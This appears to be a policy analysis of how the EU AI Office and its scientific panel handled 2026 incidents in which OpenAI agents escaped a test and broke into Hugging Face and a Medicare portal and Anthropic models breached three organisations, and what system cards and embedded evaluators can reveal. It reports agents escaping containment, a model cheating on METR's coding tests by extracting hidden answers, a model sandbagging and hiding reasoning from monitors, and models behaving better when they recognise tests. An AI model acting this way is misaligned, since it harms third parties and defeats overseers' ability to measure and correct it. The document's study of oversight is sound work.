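The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, so for its first two months the panel advised an office that could not yet compel a company to answer.

Two serious incidents became public during those months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The next day the Commission presented its enforcement team, which added 38 people to the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The detailed rules for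 evaluating models followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

In August, the AI Office used its new powers to ask companies about missing summaries of training data and to question the leading developers about security. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report from 6 October, counted more than 30 requests on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

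In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions that mattered most to the panel were about how companies secure their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of. The requests also covered testing by outside experts and how companies monitor the use of their models.

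On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen to discuss loss-of-control incidents, people's ability to monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. This was 85 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. By comparison, WHO's Emergency Committee first met 22 days after WHO heard about the pneumonia in Wuhan. The panel was new and had no emergency procedure, but the delay shows how little it could contribute soon after the incidents.

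At the meeting, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They added that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, and they were concerned that many incidents might go unreported. This account comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. These are warnings about the industry as a whole, not findings about a particular model, and nothing in the account suggests that they were based on confidential records.

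The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was its first in person. The AI Office updated members on its enforcement actions and the areas where it wanted scientific advice. Nearly six months after the panel's appointment, members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

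### How many rounds of questions were there?

The AI Office sent at least two rounds of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During a visit to Lisbon on 9 and 10 November, Virkkunen told four Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She said that on 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* both report the briefing.

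It is less clear how the October reports fit in. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Five days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had requested information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches because it found the documents the companies had provided voluntarily insufficient.

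These reports probably describe the August round of requests rather than a separate one in October. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were also the topics of the first requests. On 6 October, AFP had already named both companies as recipients. The Euronews explanation also fits August, since the companies had begun to brief the Commission in July. A third round cannot be ruled out without the text and date of each request.

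Punto Informatico wrote in October that the AI Office had sent its requests on the experts' advice, but that description fits the November round better. The European Commission says the panel has contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. Those questions cover every containment breach, any effect on the EU and later changes to safety practices, and they closely match the ones Virkkunen dated to 6 November. If they are the same, the panel's questions reached the companies four weeks after the meeting.

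Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first step is always a request for information, and that opening an investigation was also possible. Several headlines in October went further and called the requests an investigation.

### Questions without a right to the answers

The panel could avoid the formal request procedure by adding questions to the AI Office's own requests, but it might not get to read the answers. The panel regulation provides for a rapporteur to read documents that the Commission obtains on the panel's behalf, but not answers to the AI Office's own requests, even if panel members wrote some of the questions.

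The AI Office may still have shared the answers. Its update on 23 November could have been anything from a list of requests to a detailed summary of the replies. The Commission's account does not show which it was, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the November questions by then.

There is also no public sign of a qualified alert. The Commission mentions none on its page about the panel or in its report on the November meeting. A recital in the panel regulation, published on EUR-Lex, says the panel should carry out its tasks "in a transparent manner", but the regulation's list of documents to be published does not include alerts. The panel may have issued no alert, or the AI Office may have received one and kept it private.

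If the panel issued no alert, its members did not necessarily think the incidents were harmless. The AI Office knew about the July incidents before the panel met to discuss them, so it would have learned little from an alert. An alert would have been more useful for a danger the companies had not reported, but the panel had few ways to find one.

### Incident reports without an overall picture

Journalists in Lisbon asked Virkkunen whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the Commission as the AI Act requires, and she said they had. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that companies, not only these two, were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

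In July the Commission had sounded more confident. According to The Indian Express, an official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". In OpenAI's case, this can only mean before the company announced its own role, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

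Both statements can be true, because the official was describing two incidents that the companies knew about, while Virkkunen was describing several months of incidents at several companies. OpenAI may not have discovered the Medicare breach until 12 August, so it could have told the Commission everything it knew in late July and still left out an intrusion that was more than a month old.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained in Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza* that Europe had too often learned of problems from the companies themselves. He urged the AI Office to gain access to models and carry out independent evaluations. Whether the news came from a company or a newspaper, the Commission depended on someone else to notice the incident and decide to reveal it.

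The November questions should help with incidents that the companies have found but not fully described. The Commission asked how many there were, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. However, a count is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the company searched.

Suppose a company reports six breaches after checking 60% of its agents' runs. If the check caught every breach in those runs, and breaches were equally common in the rest, the true total would be about ten. If the company had checked only 10% of the runs, the same six breaches would suggest a total of about 60. The panel could learn more by asking what share of runs the company examined, how it chose them and how often its search method misses a known breach. A company can measure the last figure by planting example breaches in its own records and counting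 how many the search finds.

The AI Office would need staff to check such answers. Benifei told AFP he was worried about the office's ability to apply the Act, and said it needed political support, operational autonomy, resources and technical teams. Access to models has also been harder to get than documents. The same AFP report says the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model.

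### How long did the reports take?

The dates for Hugging Face in the table below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and those for Medicare mostly from the Australian government's timeline. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's tests back to April. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators in her speech to the panel on 9 October. A dash marks a date that these sources do not establish.

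| Incident in 2026 | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to an authority | Publication | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Between 20 and 30 July (Commission) | 16 July for the attack, by 30 July for OpenAI's role | Not known |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (Services Australia) | By 9 October | Not known, then not told |
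| Anthropic models at three organisations | April or later | – | By 30 July (Commission) | 30 July | Not checkable |
| Google DeepMind incidents | – | – | – | By 9 October | Not checkable |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify its agents as the likely attackers, and up to 54 days to do the same for the Medicare breach. One difference is that Hugging Face had noticed the attack and published it, so OpenAI could compare that report with its own records. Nobody in the Australian government had noticed the Medicare breach, so OpenAI had no outside report to prompt it. Even after OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, it may have taken another 23 days to find the Medicare breach.

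The later part of the Medicare delay counts as "not told", because OpenAI had documented the breach by then. OpenAI eventually notified the Australian agency. The date the Commission heard about the breach is not public, although Virkkunen mentioned attacks on Australian sites in October.

A panel can't classify Anthropic's delay without knowing when the company noticed each breach. If the first one happened in April and Anthropic noticed it at once, the company kept it from the public for at least three months. If Anthropic found it during a review in late July, it told the Commission almost immediately. The dates of the breach and the announcement are the same in both cases, but a panel would draw opposite conclusions about the company's honesty. For Google DeepMind, the dates of the events are also missing.

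Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for most discovery dates. If a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has a reason to claim the latest date it can. Internal messages and security logs could expose a false date, but the panel has no right to inspect them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives outsiders a second account of what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Knowing what the agents did doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff first had reason to suspect them.

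### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act has an exemption for research, testing and development. Companies could use it to dispute the AI Office's questions, because the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The Act's main duties begin when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service.

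Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, however, told AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Hugging Face attack met this condition because it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

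The comparison is a good argument for having rules on testing, but a weaker argument that this Act contains them. Governments regulate laboratories before anything leaks, by setting standards for how staff handle a virus. On the Commission's reading, the Act would apply to a test only after the escape had done damage in Europe.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, share Scannell's reading of the Act but dislike the result. In September they said that the Act does not apply to research, development or tests, that this exposes people and companies in Europe to "dangerous experiments", and that legislators should close the gap. Benifei's view carries some weight because he helped write the law. But he and his colleagues were campaigning for new legislation, so they had a reason to stress what the existing text leaves out, and their interpretation would not bind a court.

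Another argument holds whether or not an escape counts as putting a model into service. Farrell, whose analysis The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised, pointed out that the Act addresses systemic risks along a model's entire lifecycle, including pre-training, the first stage of development. On this view, a company that plans to sell a model in the EU already has to manage the risks of building it. An escape during testing would then be evidence of how well the company meets that duty, wherever it happened.

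This argument seems the strongest basis for the AI Office's questions, but it does not cover every model. Anadolu Agency lists Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model as the three that broke into outside organisations. If Anthropic never intends to sell the internal model in Europe, the lifecycle argument does not apply to it, and the Commission would have to rely on the effects of the escape. Scannell's objection would be weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the company would already have had duties as its provider.

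Under the Commission's test, the AI Office needs to know whether an incident affected the EU before it can show that the Act applies. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this in November, among other things. A company that rejected the Commission's reading could withhold information that might prove it wrong, and the AI Office would then have to look for European victims itself.

The companies were still cooperating in November despite the dispute. All of them had answered the August requests, according to Virkkunen, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to report serious incidents. The law will matter more if a company withholds an answer or challenges a fine.

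Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, that reading leaves a gap for a panel that is supposed to give early warning. A model in testing might almost escape, or might escape and reach only a server in Australia. Neither event would meet the Commission's condition of an effect on the EU market, although the panel could learn as much about the model from either one as from an attack on a European company.

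## What do developers' published tests show, and what would direct access add?

The EU panel can read a system card without anyone's permission. But the company that publishes the card also chose the tests and ran most of them, so a panel that relies on the card accepts the company's choice of tests as well as its results. With direct access, an expert could repeat a test, try a different one, or find out what the model had done inside the company.

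### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most capable model the company had widely released at the time. Its section on training data is a few sentences long and names no dataset. Most of the rest reports tests. Some measure how the model responds to harmful requests and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules). Others measure whether it stays within the limits of its task and how easily OpenAI can monitor it. A final group measures dangerous capabilities against thresholds that OpenAI sets itself. The company concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks and the lower "High" level for biological and chemical threats.

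OpenAI also chose which tests to use. For the Critical level in biology, it retired two tests and introduced three. One of the retired tests gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one protein did each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Staff who read the transcripts found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked it out from the name of a setting, which included "single_true". A reader who saw only the scores could not have discovered this flaw.

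Developers also choose the threshold for concern. In one of the new tests, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. The company admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. A panel member who thought 0.35 was already dangerous would consider Astra's score too high.

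Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a capability. A model that fails at first may succeed with better instructions, more time or extra software, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. The testers' effort matters most when a score is close to the threshold. Astra scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600, on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, and a more determined tester might have closed the gap. A company that prefers a low score has a reason to stop testing early, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example had a reason to choose an imprecise investigation.

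Honest system cards can also contain mistakes. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. A reader of the original card would have had to rerun the tests to notice the error.

### How scoring can decide the result

In June 2026, METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

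Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its draft answers that showed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
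|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success probably overstates that ability, because finding a bug in a test takes a different skill from finishing a week's work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

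METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. The independent evaluator therefore relied partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating. A panel that read only "11.3 hours" would not have known this, or that the model cheated.

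The second example is how OpenAI scored refusals. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a test question about biological threats, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI counted such refusals as correct answers in its tests for the High level. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the consensus score of human experts on the same questions. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), and its score rose to 54 (90%) when refusals and partial answers were counted as correct.

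Whether Astra passed the threshold therefore depended on the 16 questions in between. Each question has four options, so random guessing would have added about four correct answers and brought the score to 70%. If Astra had done as well on these questions as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%.

OpenAI's choice is cautious because it guards against overlooking a dangerous ability. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls it defensible but argues that it is a decision about which error to prefer, and that the card presents it like a technical decision. The choice also makes models harder to compare, because a model that learns to refuse more often gets a higher danger score even if it knows no more than before. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to more frequent refusals.

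The overall conclusion is the same either way, because Astra passed the thresholds of two other biology tests without any adjustment and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI also published both sets of scores, so readers can choose between them. But it could have resolved the doubt better by running the 60 questions on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. It used such a version for some of its Critical tests. An outsider would need OpenAI's permission to run the questions on one.

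### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power used for training. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices.

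The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The previous year's average was 58, but the fall is partly because the researchers tightened several indicators and added new ones, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises caution about the comparison. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, which the new criteria can't explain. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

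Companies tend to publish test results for both capabilities and risks, but they often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model has seen the questions in training, it may score well only because it remembers the answers.

The Index measures how much a company discloses, so IBM's 95 does not mean that its models are safe. The Index also does not single out the facts a panel needs most. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, was also vice-chair of the group that worked on the Code's transparency chapter, though the result favors the Code only slightly.

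The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the transparency ranking, although the unravelling argument says that companies with good results should disclose them to stand out. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities. This fits Dye's explanation of silence, since readers often don't know which tests a company ran.

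In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). The second International AI Safety Report, guided by 100 experts, found experts divided over loss of control, with some considering outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others not, according to a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. Better access could settle narrower questions, such as whether a particular model has tried to escape its test environment, but not that disagreement, since much of it concerns future systems.

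### What each level of access can show

| Access | What it can establish | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model behaves for ordinary users | Abilities behind the safeguards, and unreleased models |
| Model with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How well the safeguards work, and how the company uses the model |
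| Internal versions, weights and reasoning | How a behaviour developed in training, and plans the model writes down | Reasoning it does not write down, and how staff responded to warnings |
| Company records and staff | Past incidents, monitoring and decisions | Whatever nobody recorded or the evaluators had no time to read |

A tester with only public access can compare different companies' models on the same tests. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's system card mostly compares Astra with the company's own earlier models, so a reader could not get this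 ranking from it. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it has also run tests with OpenAI and developed some with Nvidia.

Public access would not have helped with the 16 questions that Astra refused. For its tests of Sol, METR received both the normal model and a "railfree" version without safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. The difference between the two versions matters to a panel because safeguards can fail. If a dangerous ability appears only in the railfree version, only the safeguards keep the public from using it, and testers need to attack the normal version to learn how much protection they provide.

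A company's most capable model may not be public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report, and the companies approved which non-public information the public report could include.

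A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in its final answer, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading what the model writes.

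Some dangers are visible only in the company's records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and that the risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells monitoring software and has since become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument. California's attorney general has alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No test of a finished model could confirm or refute that number.

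Records are useful only if someone has time to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

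### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in tests. METR found that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of this problem in Astra's system card, adding that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

Running more tests of the same kind does not correct the error that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is still too low by a factor of ten.

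This also makes improvement hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because a company that catches and reports cheating would probably catch something worse. METR also warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide its faults.

In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or better at avoiding notice. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which the company told it to do so, which makes OpenAI's explanation more likely but does not prove it.

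An evaluator with access to training records could check for practices that may teach a model to hide misbehaviour. If a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids this kind of training. An outsider cannot tell from testing the finished model whether the company trained it this way.

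### The dispute over Mythos

In 2026, European authorities struggled to get even the lower levels of access. Anthropic first showed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, in April and limited it to selected institutions. By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model.

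In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos, though it later eased the restrictions. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. The two versions may well share weaknesses, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

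The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the original Mythos, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at the time.

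The institute may have missed three more models that month. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro could not get either company to confirm the report. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier in September, so the policy may only require that US authorities test new models before the institute does.

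These exclusions are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic was not hiding it from every outside tester, and a rule about nationality would apply to safe and dangerous models alike. But the exclusions left European authorities more dependent on what the companies and the US government chose to tell them.

ENISA had to negotiate for access, but the AI Office has had the legal power to demand it since August. The AI Office has not yet faced a determined refusal from the US government. If the US government asked a company to withhold a model and the Commission ordered it to provide the model, the company would have to refuse one of them, and the Commission might wait a long time for its evidence.

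### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's account of its external testing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators broader access, similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" would work inside a company for weeks or months and study how it trains and uses its models.

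Anthropic has started to carry out its pledge. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and METR's reports will better show how much the team could see.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

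| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
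| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This access covers much more than a system card. OpenAI will provide intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will use training records to check whether OpenAI's methods rewarded models for subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which could find flaws like the telltale setting in the protein test.

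OpenAI's programme gives assessors less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

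The rules on publication are more favourable to the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

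This last provision would help a panel because a refusal to confirm a statement, unlike ordinary silence, shows that an evaluator had a specific question and did not get an answer on the record.

Employees must also feel free to talk. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

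Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI was not legally required to run, but argues that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The published terms support his argument. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

### Security, cost and independence

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic notes that some information about its safety work could help malicious users or competitors. Testers most need the version of a model without safeguards, which would also do the most harm if someone stole it. When journalists asked the Commission in May how it would protect a model it had access to, its spokesman gave no specifics.

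Testing on the company's premises reduces this risk, because the model never leaves the building, but it also makes it easier for the company to see what the evaluators are looking for. A company could also satisfy part of the demand at little risk by running an outsider's questions on the unrestricted version and returning the answers. That would have been enough for Astra's 16 refused questions, but not for investigating an incident, because evaluators often do not know what to ask until they have seen the records.

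A thorough investigation with direct access takes a lot of work. Apollo's team of six will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI on one set of questions. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent 18 person-days on site. A panel of 60 experts with other jobs could not do this for every leading model, so it will mostly depend on specialised evaluators.

Embedded evaluators need to be paid, and the company they assess is the obvious source of money. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in it and do not depend on it financially. Yet according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic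 happy. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

A contract can still constrain evaluators who take no money. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the resulting post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

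The Commission is trying to address both problems. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the AI Office's plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from a provider's management, money and operations. The office presented the plan to experts from 19 organisations in July. The Commission has also hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to help it watch for loss of control, according to The Irish Times. This gives it expertise that no AI company pays for, but the field is small. METR now works with OpenAI, Anthropic and the Commission, and a confidentiality agreement with one of the companies might prevent METR from telling the Commission what it has seen there.

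Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. The teams would answer to a public authority, so the company could neither choose them nor end their contract. They could also report their findings to the AI Office without the company's approval. But many of the laboratories are in the United States, and after the dispute over Mythos, the US government seems unlikely to welcome European officials into them. Evaluators whom the companies admit voluntarily may therefore be the best source of inside evidence for some time.

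Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators will achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions about AI development. The AI Office could give the findings some influence by reading the assessors' reports alongside a company's own. The panel could do the same with the published versions, if those versions explain which questions the evaluators could not answer.

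Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because an evaluator inside a company may still not recognise when the company has made a judgement call. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such decisions, and that companies explain what they decided at each point. OpenAI would then have to list its treatment of refusals beside the choices other companies made about the same problem. The explanations would take little work to produce, and the panel could use them without seeing confidential documents. But a company could describe a decision misleadingly, and only someone with access to its records would be likely to notice.

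## Which evidence can be gathered without the monitored party's help?

System cards and embedded evaluators both depend on the developer's consent. Some dangers also leave evidence outside the monitored party's control, such as in the air, at a foreign airport or in a victim's server logs. One well-documented case is CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production by 2010. Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat.

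### A banned gas in the air

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, compared measurements of the air with government reports, which showed almost no production since 2006. Old foam was still leaking the gas, but less each year, so scientists expected its concentration to fall faster each year. Instead, it fell by a steady 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, and by 2015–2017 the decline had slowed to about 0.4% a year.

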